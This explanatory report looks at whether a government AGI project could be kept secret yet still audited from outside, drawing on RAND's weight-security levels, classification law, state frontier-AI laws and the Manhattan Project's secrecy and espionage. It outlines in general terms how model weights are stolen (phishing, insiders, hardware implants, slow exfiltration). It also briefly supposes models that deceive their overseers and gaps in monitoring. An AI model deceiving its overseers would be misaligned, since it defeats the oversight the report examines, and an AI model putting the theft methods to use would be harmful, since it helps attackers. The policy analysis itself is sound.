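# Secrecy and Outside Audit of Government AGI Projects

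## Why a state AGI project would be secret, and what outside audit means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. In a state AGI project, a government runs, owns or directs the effort to build such a system, alone or with allies. The United States has not publicly acknowledged any such project. Private companies currently build the most capable models, and any account of a government project has to rely on published proposals and analogies with older secret programs.

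A government that started an AGI project would have strong reasons to classify it, legally restricting access to approved people. Rivals would try to steal the model and the methods behind it. But classification also shuts out auditors, reporters and independent scientists, who are often the people to notice that a system is unsafe, that its builders have made a mistake or that an official is abusing it. Governments have faced this conflict before with nuclear weapons, ciphers and surveillance. A project is externally auditable if people outside its chain of command can examine it and report what they find. An internal safety team does not count, however good its work, because it answers to the project's director.

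### Why a stolen model stays stolen

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, and running the model is arithmetic on them. Anyone who copies the file of weights has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the nonprofit research organization RAND, explains why this makes the weights such an attractive target. Training GPT-4 reportedly took $78 million of computing, on top of the data and research, and a thief avoids all of that expense. The thief still needs computers to run the model, at an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs to know the layout of the network, which they may be able to work out from the weights.

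Stealing a model's weights usually takes several steps. An attacker might trick an employee into giving up a password, use it to reach an internal server, exploit a software flaw unknown to the vendor, and then copy the weights out slowly enough to avoid setting off an alarm. RAND listed 38 such "attack vectors", including bribing staff, planting a job candidate, tampering with a supplier's equipment and picking up stray signals from hardware. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) run to terabytes, which helps the defender a little. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying out two terabytes takes 23 days.

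Once a model's weights leak, nobody can recall them. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. The thief can duplicate the copy for almost nothing and run it on machines the owner cannot reach. Account bans, usage logs and filters run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to the stolen copy. Any refusals trained into the weights remain, but more training can remove them. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model had already leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

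To say how much protection is enough, RAND defined five security levels by the attacker that each should stop.

| Level | Attacks that a system at this level can probably stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
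| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tightly restricted access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Fully disconnected network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

A state AGI project would need SL5 because it would be a top-priority target for the world's best-equipped intelligence services. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. The experts it interviewed disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

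Later work has made the goal more concrete but has not reached it. A nonprofit task force of security engineers, founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The design puts the weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection, physically limits how fast data can leave, and borrows its building rules from the government's rooms for classified intelligence. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only government has the authority and capabilities that SL5 requires.

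Thieves have also gone after more than model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In September 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies warned of what the NSA called "industrial-scale distillation campaigns", in which one model is trained on the answers of another. MeriTalk reported that the agencies named six Chinese companies, which had drawn billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. A government project with no public users would close off that route, but it would also lose every outside tester who works through public access.

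### Five different secrets

Securing weights at SL5 already requires something close to a classified facility, but that does not mean everything about the project has to be secret. The project involves at least five kinds of information, and the case for hiding each is different.

The case for secrecy is clearest for the *weights*. A rival who gets them has the whole model, and the public could do little with the raw numbers. But the public does lose independent experiments, since the deepest tests of a model require direct access to its internals. Scientists could still run those tests inside the secure building if the project let them in.

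*Training methods* are harder to keep secret. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. A rival who learned a few years' worth of such methods could save that much work. People can also carry a method out in their heads or reveal it over dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalization as the main defense, which means dividing the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. This weakens oversight, because if a training method produces a dangerous flaw, outside scientists cannot criticize the method and fewer insiders know enough to understand the whole problem.

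There are strong reasons both to keep a model's *capabilities* secret and to disclose them. Suppose a model can break into well-defended networks. A rival that hears of it learns that this is possible, how far behind it is and what it should patch. But hospitals, banks and power companies would need the same warning, and a legislature cannot decide whether such a system should exist if it does not know that it does. A capability disclosure is a public statement of what a model can do that leaves out how to build it. It would give a rival some of this information but withhold the most useful part.

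*Safety findings* have the weakest case for secrecy. If testers discover that a model deceives its overseers, publishing that finding mainly gives a rival a reason to check its own model, which is good for everyone. Some findings could help an attacker, such as a working method for getting past the model's safeguards or a gap in the project's monitoring. The project can usually publish the fault without the details needed to exploit it. If it publishes nothing, other developers may repeat the error, and the public is exposed to a risk it doesn't know about.

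The project's *decisions and rules* determine who may use the model, against whom, what it must refuse and who can shut it down. An enemy would gain a good deal from a list of current operations but very little from knowing whether the model may be used against the country's own citizens, or who must approve that. Citizens need to know those rules to hold anyone to them. Marking the whole project Top Secret would treat all five kinds alike.

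### How American classification works

Executive Order 13526, a presidential order from 2009, sets the basic rules for classification. Officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to whether its release could reasonably be expected to cause damage, serious damage or "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. The government must own, produce or control the information, so an official cannot simply classify a private company's model. Nuclear weapons data are an exception, because they are secret from the moment anyone creates them. A state AGI project would meet the requirement of government ownership, production or control from its first day.

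To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, which the government grants after a background check and can withdraw. The person must also have a "need to know," meaning that whoever holds the information judges that the person requires it for an authorized government task. A cleared auditor can therefore still be refused access, and an auditor who gets access may not freely publish what they learn. For its most sensitive work, an agency can set up a special access program, which has its own access list and stricter rules. The government does not acknowledge that some of these programs exist. For a few, the defense secretary can waive the normal reports to Congress and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee.

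The order bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare anyone embarrassment. But the agency that classified the information is the first to judge whether it complied. An outsider who doubts that judgment has two main legal routes for challenging it, both narrow.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but its first exemption covers properly classified material. A requester can sue, and the judge may read the documents in private, but judges give substantial weight to an agency's sworn statement that release would do harm. An agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that the records exist. Otherwise, outsiders have to wait. Historically valuable records open by default after 25 years, with exceptions, and that is a long time in a field that changes as fast as AI.

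The other route is a lawsuit by someone the project has harmed, but the government can invoke the state secrets privilege. The head of a department formally tells the court that disclosing certain evidence would endanger national security. A judge who accepts the claim excludes the evidence and sometimes dismisses the whole case. The Supreme Court set the precedent in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows of three civilians who had died in the crash of a bomber carrying secret electronics asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the electronics.

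### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in Just Security that AI makes all of this worse. Deeks calls national security decision-making a black box already, because it is classified, Congress has few staff and limited expertise to oversee it, and the courts largely defer to the president's officials. Many AI systems are black boxes too, because their users and even their programmers generally cannot see how the systems reach a result. Deeks calls the use of AI inside secret agencies a "double black box".

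The two kinds of opacity compound each other. An overseer who asks whether a secret operation was lawful must now also ask whether the AI tool behind it complied with the law. Judging whether a policy was wise means judging the quality of the machine's predictions. When something goes wrong, blame may fall on an official, on a programmer or on nobody. Officials who could already decline to explain a decision because it was classified may now not understand it themselves. Deeks does not assume bad intent, but worries that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, which people with a different outlook would correct if they had access.

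Deeks was writing about agencies that use AI tools, and the argument needs some adjustment for an agency that builds AGI. One adjustment is hopeful, because a model is not wholly closed to researchers who can run it thousands of times, vary the input and inspect its internals. A government that chooses to classify the model excludes most of the people who would do this. The other adjustment is less hopeful. Deeks counts technology companies among the outsiders who might restrain the government, because it depends on their systems. That restraint would weaken or disappear if the government owned the model or took over the company. EFF, the digital rights group, raised a related fear after President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. It warned that once agencies rely on private models, the state may argue that training data and algorithms must be secret as well. EFF was making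 a prediction and offered no case in which this had happened.

### What outsiders can demand of private developers

Companies keep secrets too, so the fair comparison for a state project is what the law makes private developers reveal. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model they release, summaries of their risk assessments. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers may redact what they publish to protect national security, but they must describe and justify each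 redaction as far as national security allows, and keep the full text for five years.

Much of this depends on whether a company releases its model. If the company uses the model only internally, the state receives periodic confidential risk summaries, and the public sees no report on the model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires published frameworks and sets a 72-hour limit for incident reports, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither state requires an independent audit, and New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

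Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act and with its own framework, and may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, unredacted. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, take no copies and keep them confidential. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version.

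None of the three states could force a federal AGI project to do the same. The Illinois act applies to a "person" who trains a frontier model, which it defines to include only nongovernmental bodies. The Illinois and California laws both exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the risks that developers must manage. Even if a legislature deleted those words, the Constitution would still protect a federal project from state regulation. In *Mayo v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court held that Florida could not make the federal government submit its fertilizer to state inspection. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), it extended that protection to contractors who run federally owned plants, unless Congress clearly authorizes the state to regulate them.

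A private company working under federal contract in its own data center is a less certain case. It is still a "person", and state law would apply to its ordinary business. But it could redact anything related to national security, and it could not lawfully show classified material to an auditor who lacked a clearance. Only Congress or the president could give a state AGI project the kind of audit that Illinois requires of companies.

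### Four tests for any check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that a serious audit of an AI company requires deep but secure access to non-public information, real expertise, independence from the company, and clear reporting of the results. The same four tests apply to a government project, except that someone must also have the authority to act on the report. Customers and investors can punish a company after a bad report, but they can't take their business away from a secret agency, so without that authority a clear report may have no effect.

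*Access* means that the checkers can see the model, the records and the staff for themselves, and choose what to look at, rather than rely on what the project shows them. *Competence* means that they can understand what they see. This is hard even with full access. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the organization under audit only at the highest level. Nobody can yet perform an audit at that level. *Independence* means that neither the project nor the officials above it can choose, pay, dismiss or silence the checkers. *Power to make findings count* means that when the checkers report a fault, someone has to fix it, stop work or answer in public.

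The Illinois auditor does well on access and competence. The statute grants broad access and requires the auditor to demonstrate competence, including experience with specialists in the safety of frontier models. The auditor is only partly independent. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the company still picks and pays the auditor. The auditor also has little power. It can describe a violation and recommend a remedy but cannot halt a training run or a release. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million and then $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For the smallest company that the audit rule covers, $3 million is about 0.6 percent of annual revenue.

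## The Manhattan Project: kept from Congress, penetrated by Soviet spies

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The Army took it over in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. It employed about 120,000 people at a time and cost some $2 billion, yet most of Congress, the public and its own workforce learned its purpose only when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Advocates of a government AGI effort often take it as their model. It is also an unusually good test of what secrecy achieves, because records now show both what the project hid from Congress and what Soviet spies learned anyway.

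### Need to know

Groves relied mainly on compartmentalization. According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history from the National Counterintelligence Center, employees could have only the classified information their jobs required, and they worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. The Army applied the same principle to ordinary business. It divided up plant blueprints, had equipment made in one place and assembled in another, and split orders for raw materials among suppliers so that none of them could guess the purpose.

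The rules also limited what scientists could tell each other. A June 1943 agreement between the Chicago laboratory, which worked on reactors, and the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb, named the people who could exchange information and the subjects they could not discuss, including weapons and the project's timetable. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that the policy meant doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". British scientists found that the Americans used the policy as an excuse to withhold information from them.

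Leo Szilard, another physicist on the project, told Congress after the war that without compartmentalization the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. Different groups had held the facts that pointed to producing enough uranium-235 (the form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), and nobody had put them together. The number can't be checked, and Szilard was one of the policy's fiercest critics. But Arthur Compton, a milder critic who ran the Chicago laboratory, had similar worries, and in December 1942 he asked for more senior people to be exempt from compartmentalization.

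J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, tried to reconcile Groves's rules with the open exchange that most of the scientists wanted, as shown by a memo that the historian Alex Wellerstein reproduces in *Documents from Restricted Data*. Oppenheimer also insisted on weekly scientific meetings, which the Nuclear Museum describes as an exception for the top scientists "inside the fence". A state AGI project would also have to decide how openly its safety testers and the people who train the model could exchange information.

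### How Congress paid for the bomb

Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, saw Congress as a security risk. At the end of 1942, he wrote to President Roosevelt that building a bomb would take about $400 million, which turned out to be about a fifth of the final cost. In the letter, quoted in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011), Bush said that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", and he advised Roosevelt to ask for money to spend at his own discretion. Bush also feared that no committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction, and Wellerstein thinks he was probably right.

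At first the War Department used money Congress had approved for other things, such as the work of the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 that was too slow. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and Army Chief of Staff George Marshall met privately with House leaders, and Stimson and Bush did the same in the Senate. Congress then approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson says only seven or eight lawmakers knew what the money was for. One senator was called an hour before the meeting and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going. A reporter who heard the secret from a congressman kept quiet after House Speaker Sam Rayburn appealed to his patriotism.

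The informed lawmakers could have refused to fund the project, but they had little competence to judge it. Senator Elmer Thomas, who attended one of the meetings, later wrote that he had never heard of fission before. The lawmakers had to rely on the reputations of the men who presented the project.

Other members of Congress learned less. In February 1945, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) described a "growing restlessness" about the project's size and cost. Patterson had just told a House subcommittee that the department had spent $1.2 billion, and had declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object, but Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who often inspected military sites, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself,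 but that Bush and the country's most capable companies supported it. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel eventually visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with a few other congressmen. Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money, though Edmondson warns against taking Groves's accounts at face value.

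Senator Harry Truman came closer to conducting an outside audit. He chaired a committee famous for exposing corruption and incompetence in the defense program, and in June 1943 it began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the project was about to make plutonium. Groves had Secretary of War Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility. At one point the committee also decided to visit Pasco, but the War Department refused. Although the committee was independent and knew how to investigate waste, it accepted Stimson's assurance in place of access.

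Accounts differ on how much Truman knew before he became president. The Department of Energy says he did not know the project existed until he took office in April 1945. Wellerstein says that Truman had learned something of its goal as a senator and had even leaked it to a constituent, which would partly justify Bush's fears. Either way, Stimson and Groves did not fully brief him until April 25, thirteen days after Roosevelt's death. Three months later, Truman approved the order to use the bomb.

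Supervision within the government was also loose. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview (Part 4)*, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves said that a superior should not have allowed him to go "freewheeling" as he did.

### What Fuchs and Hall passed to the Soviet Union

The secrecy worked against Germany and Japan. Neither country got a spy into the project, according to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*. Physicists in the United States, rather than Groves, were responsible for one of the most valuable secrets. From 1940 on, they chose to withhold their own papers, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor (Mark and Scher 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

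But halting publication can also reveal a secret. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American papers on fission had suddenly stopped appearing, and wrote to Stalin to warn him. Soviet intelligence had already heard of the British and American plans in September 1941, before the Army took charge of the project.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had volunteered his services to Soviet intelligence in 1941. He worked in the laboratory's Theoretical Division and passed on detailed information about the design of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944. Hall's material was less detailed, but it covered implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates, and helped the Soviets confirm what Fuchs had told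 them. Neither man knew about the other. The project's counterintelligence officers learned of the spying at Los Alamos only after the war.

Manhattan Project security officers conducted more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the official history cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Agents posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers. Security officers also warned Groves about the communist associations of Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, but Groves cleared him because the project needed him. The vetting did not detect Fuchs, who was spying at the same laboratory.

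The Department of Energy estimates that espionage sped up the first Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. That bomb, tested in August 1949, was almost identical in design to one the Americans had tested four years earlier. The historian John Earl Haynes puts the benefit higher in the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies*, saying the Soviets avoided the Americans' dead ends and finished at a fraction of the cost, time and manpower. The two estimates are hard to compare, since a program can save a lot of money without finishing much sooner. The Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium, so even a good description of the bomb could save them only part of the work.

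Someone who stole an AI model's weights would have far less left to do than the Soviet Union did after stealing the bomb's secrets, so a breach like the one at Los Alamos could give the thief a working AGI at once. This strengthens the case for guarding the weights, but it does not justify keeping Congress out, because the scientists who passed on the bomb's secrets were cleared to work on the project.

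### The Smyth Report

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published a history of the project. Henry DeWolf Smyth, the chairman of Princeton's physics department, had been writing it since 1944. Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, was one of the editors who checked it for security (Wellerstein 2012, *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*). Senior officials argued over whether to release it, and Truman made the final decision.

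Smyth and Tolman used written criteria to decide what information could be released. It had to help readers understand the project or be of real scientific interest. It also had to meet at least one of four conditions: competent scientists already knew it; they could work it out from existing knowledge once they knew that the bomb had worked; it had no real bearing on making bombs; or fifteen scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a college laboratory within a year.

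These rules favored physics, much of which had been published before the war. The report explained fission, described how reactors make plutonium and outlined several ways of separating uranium. It left out implosion and most of the chemistry and engineering that a rival would need. Smyth recalled in a piece for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that he had meant to call the report "Atomic Bombs". The printers left those words off for secrecy. Someone was supposed to add them with a rubber stamp, but nobody did.

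Officials defended the release as serving both security and the public's need to know. They expected intense curiosity after Hiroshima and thought publishing some information would make the rest easier to protect, according to the Department of Energy's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*. Groves maintained that the report gave away nothing important, but critics, including scientists close to the project, thought it gave away a great deal. It did tell foreign governments which methods had worked, though the Soviet Union already had better information from Fuchs.

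The Smyth Report is an early example of something close to a capability disclosure, and its criteria for what to release would suit AI quite well. An official could ask whether a small team at another laboratory would find the same result within a year. But the report came out after the government had used two bombs, so it could inform only the debate about what to do next. The same would be true if a state AGI project disclosed its system's capabilities only after using it.

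### Information that is born secret

The debate over what to do next began with a bill to give a new atomic commission sweeping powers. Groves and Bush testified for it. Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put the program under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission from the start of 1947.

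The act also created a new kind of secret called "Restricted Data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power, except what the commission decided was safe to publish. Restricted Data is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out without access to government files. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

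The same act gave Congress much more oversight than it had during the war. It set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Anyone who cites the act as a precedent for classifying AI research should mention that it created this standing oversight as well as tightening secrecy toward the public.

The main court test of the born-secret idea came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had pieced together the working principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish his findings, and the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop it. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred publication while the case went on. The magazine's lawyers accepted security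 clearances to read the secret evidence. Its editors refused clearances because the terms would have restricted what they could print, so they could not see the full case against them.

The government's position then weakened. A researcher found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where someone had put it after declassifying it by mistake. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the information in Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published in November. No higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

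Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable precedent for applying the idea to AI research, but they expect trouble with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A ban on publishing research would be a "classic prior restraint", which stops speech before it happens and which courts presume is unconstitutional. The government would have to prove that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. New rules would also need an act of Congress.

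That kind of threat would be harder to prove for most AI research than for a bomb design. A training method may have thousands of harmless uses, and its dangers may depend on models that nobody has built yet. An injunction could do harm even if it were later lifted. The one against Morland's article delayed its publication by more than six months.

A state AGI project could use clearances and contracts to bind its own staff to secrecy without any new law, so a born-secret rule would matter most to outsiders. If a university researcher independently discovered that a common training method makes models deceive their overseers, publishing the finding could become a crime. The project would then lose criticism from researchers who had never sought access to it.

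### Research that managers prefer not to see

Another argument for secrecy, besides keeping out spies, is that it helps agencies try ideas that an open organization would reject. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) makes this case with a mathematical model of a researcher and a manager. In the model, a researcher in an open agency needs the manager's approval even for a small pilot study. If the idea is controversial or likely to fail, the manager refuses, because whoever approved it would be blamed for any scandal. In a secret agency, the researcher can run the pilot alone, take more of the personal risk and tell the manager only if the results are promising.

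In the model, the manager has a reason to stay ignorant. A manager who asks questions must either stop the work or share the blame for it, while one who doesn't ask still benefits if the research succeeds. Managers may therefore choose not to monitor, even when monitoring is free and perfectly accurate and they want exactly the same things as the researcher. Joseph and Poznansky extend the argument to Congress, which may tolerate some abuse because it also wants the inventions and fears leaks.

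The first case is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a method of mind control. In 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, gave the chemist Sidney Gottlieb $300,000, free of the usual financial controls, to run it. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge, including men whom sex workers had lured to a safe house in San Francisco. Frank Olson, a civilian employee of the Army, died in a fall from a hotel window after the team drugged him. Dulles sent Gottlieb a letter criticizing his judgment, but the experiments continued. Gottlieb eventually concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful. By the time Congress asked for the files, Gottlieb had destroyed them on the orders of Richard Helms, who had become the agency's director.

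The second case is CORONA, the first American spy satellite. The Air Force secretary, Donald Quarles, refused to let the team build even a mockup without his approval and would not fund serious development. The team then planned to announce that the satellite was canceled and to restart it secretly under the CIA, whose director could spend money without receipts. CORONA later succeeded.

The cases illustrate the argument better than they prove it. Gottlieb never explained why he kept the details from his managers, and the missing files make his motives hard to recover. Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, complicates the CORONA case because it changed official attitudes to satellites. The Air Force might well have funded the project after that. The paper treats the period after Sputnik as effectively a separate case.

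Still, the mechanism is a serious problem for internal oversight of a state AGI project. Suppose a team wants to train a model with a method that might make it more capable but harder to control. The project's director might prefer to hear about it only if it works. Giving the director more authority to monitor the team would not help, since the director could already look and has a reason not to. An outside checker would need to be able to ask about the team's work and have no share in the credit for its success.

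### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Comparisons between AI and the atomic bomb are now common in Washington. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts part of the comparison but thinks it is misdirecting AI policy. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, which Gibbons sees as a useful warning about leaving enormous decisions to one person. The heads of AI companies also make decisions that could harm millions, but the harm comes after they release a product and other people misuse it. Nuclear weapons are not released to the public. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with a wartime race.

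If a state AGI project never released its model, Gibbons's warning about one person's authority would apply more directly, because a president or project director could decide alone how to use the model.

The historian Adam Tooze objects to the comparison for a different reason. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) argues that such analogies are comforting because everyone knows the world managed the nuclear arms race. In Caixin's *No, the AI Race Is Not a Modern "Manhattan Project"* (2026), Tooze adds that AI developed in the private sector, around search engines and advertising. Groves could hide a program that had barely begun, but a government that took over AI development now would start with companies' existing methods and staff, and its rivals would already know what it was trying to build.

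AI and nuclear weapons also differ in the materials they require. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that bombs need uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, while technical knowledge can spread without limit. After 1945, governments could slow the spread of bombs by controlling those materials, even when the physics was public. With AI, governments have fewer such materials to control, although advanced chips are a partial substitute.

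Defenders of the comparison mostly draw lessons other than secrecy. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) says that the real lessons are talent and steady research funding, and that China has learned them better than the United States. A government could follow that advice without hiding anything from Congress. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* comes closer to defending the secrecy. It credits the Army with building and guarding the secret cities and giving scientists a protected place to work. The Army did do this, but Fuchs and Hall were among the scientists working inside, and they spied from there.

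## What published plans for a government AGI project say about secrecy and audit

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It was the first recommendation in the commission's annual report, but the report barely explained it, according to Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*. A few other authors have described in more detail how such a project might run, who would be inside it and what outsiders would learn.

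Only some published plans for a government AGI project advocate one. Most people who want state control worry about China, but in October 2026 Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* called for public ownership, arguing that oligarchs should not control what Ackerman regards as a weapon of mass destruction.

### The case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known argument for a secret project in June 2024. In Situational Awareness' *The Project*, he predicted that the government would take charge by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge under something like a defense contract, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. His case for closing the doors has five premises:

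1. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, will decide military power. A lead of a few months could settle a war, and by the early 2030s today's American arsenal will probably be obsolete.
2. China will therefore make stealing the weights a top intelligence priority, and other states will try as well.
3. A private company probably cannot stop a leading intelligence service. Stopping one takes extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work inside a SCIF (a facility built for handling classified information), limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and government protection of the data centers.
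4. Safety depends on keeping the lead. A country that is ahead can delay a training run for three months to investigate a warning sign. If a rival has stolen the model, everyone is at the mercy of the rival's precautions.
5. Someone has to command such a system. A government constrained by a constitution, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders is a better-tested choice than a chief executive.

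The fourth premise matters most here because it makes secrecy a safety measure. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach sees a contradiction in Aschenbrenner's overall position. Aschenbrenner also expects current methods of alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) to work, and in Dubach's view someone that optimistic would not demand wartime custody of the research. But a perfectly obedient model would be even more worth stealing, so optimism about alignment does little to weaken the case for guarding it.

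These premises justify guarding the weights. To justify hiding the model's capabilities as well, an advocate would have to add that news of a breakthrough makes rivals work faster.

Aschenbrenner thinks Congress will probably have to be involved, both to approve trillions of dollars and to provide checks and balances. In a footnote, he adds that the government should probably not hide the project from Congress as it hid the Manhattan Project during the Second World War, and he suggests Senate confirmation for key officials. He also suggests that allied governments could be another check. But he leaves open how any of this would work, and complains that hardly anyone has thought about it. He names no auditor and does not discuss what the government would tell the public.

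### Gladstone AI: a project too large to hide

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security, spent a year on the practical questions a government AGI project would raise. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers. The Harrises blacked out parts of the public version and randomized the length of the gaps.

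They take the threat of theft at least as seriously as Aschenbrenner does. They would put the data centers far from cities, and they count FOIA requests and "leaky municipal record-keeping" among the ways an enemy could learn security-critical details. They also want the project to run offensive operations against rival projects from the start.

Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that the United States could not conceal the project's existence, because it would use so much electricity. Spreading the computers over several states would not help, since intelligence specialists thought the links between the sites would be too vulnerable. Harris and Harris conclude that China would know about the project from the beginning. That removes much of the reason to deny that it exists, although a rival could know about the project without knowing what the model can do.

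Much of their report concerns who would control the resulting system. They warn that a political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. They want checks in place before anyone needs them, and a way to halt work if spies get in, the system looks too difficult to control, or oversight is failing. Dozens of people in government and the labs also told them that companies use their policy teams to filter what officials learn. They therefore recommend that the oversight team talk to the researchers directly and constantly, and that the project protect whistleblowers and impose a duty to report problems. One executive suggested a full-time ombudsman for AI control with some authority over development, but the ombudsman would report to the project's leaders and so would not be independent.

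Two of their practical suggestions could affect oversight in ways they do not explore. They consider government clearances far too slow for data-center contractors and prefer private background checks, but do not say whether such checks would also suffice for auditors. They also want "no-year" funding, which an agency can keep after the fiscal year ends, and acknowledge that this would weaken Congress's power over the budget. In 1944, refusing money was the main power the few informed lawmakers had.

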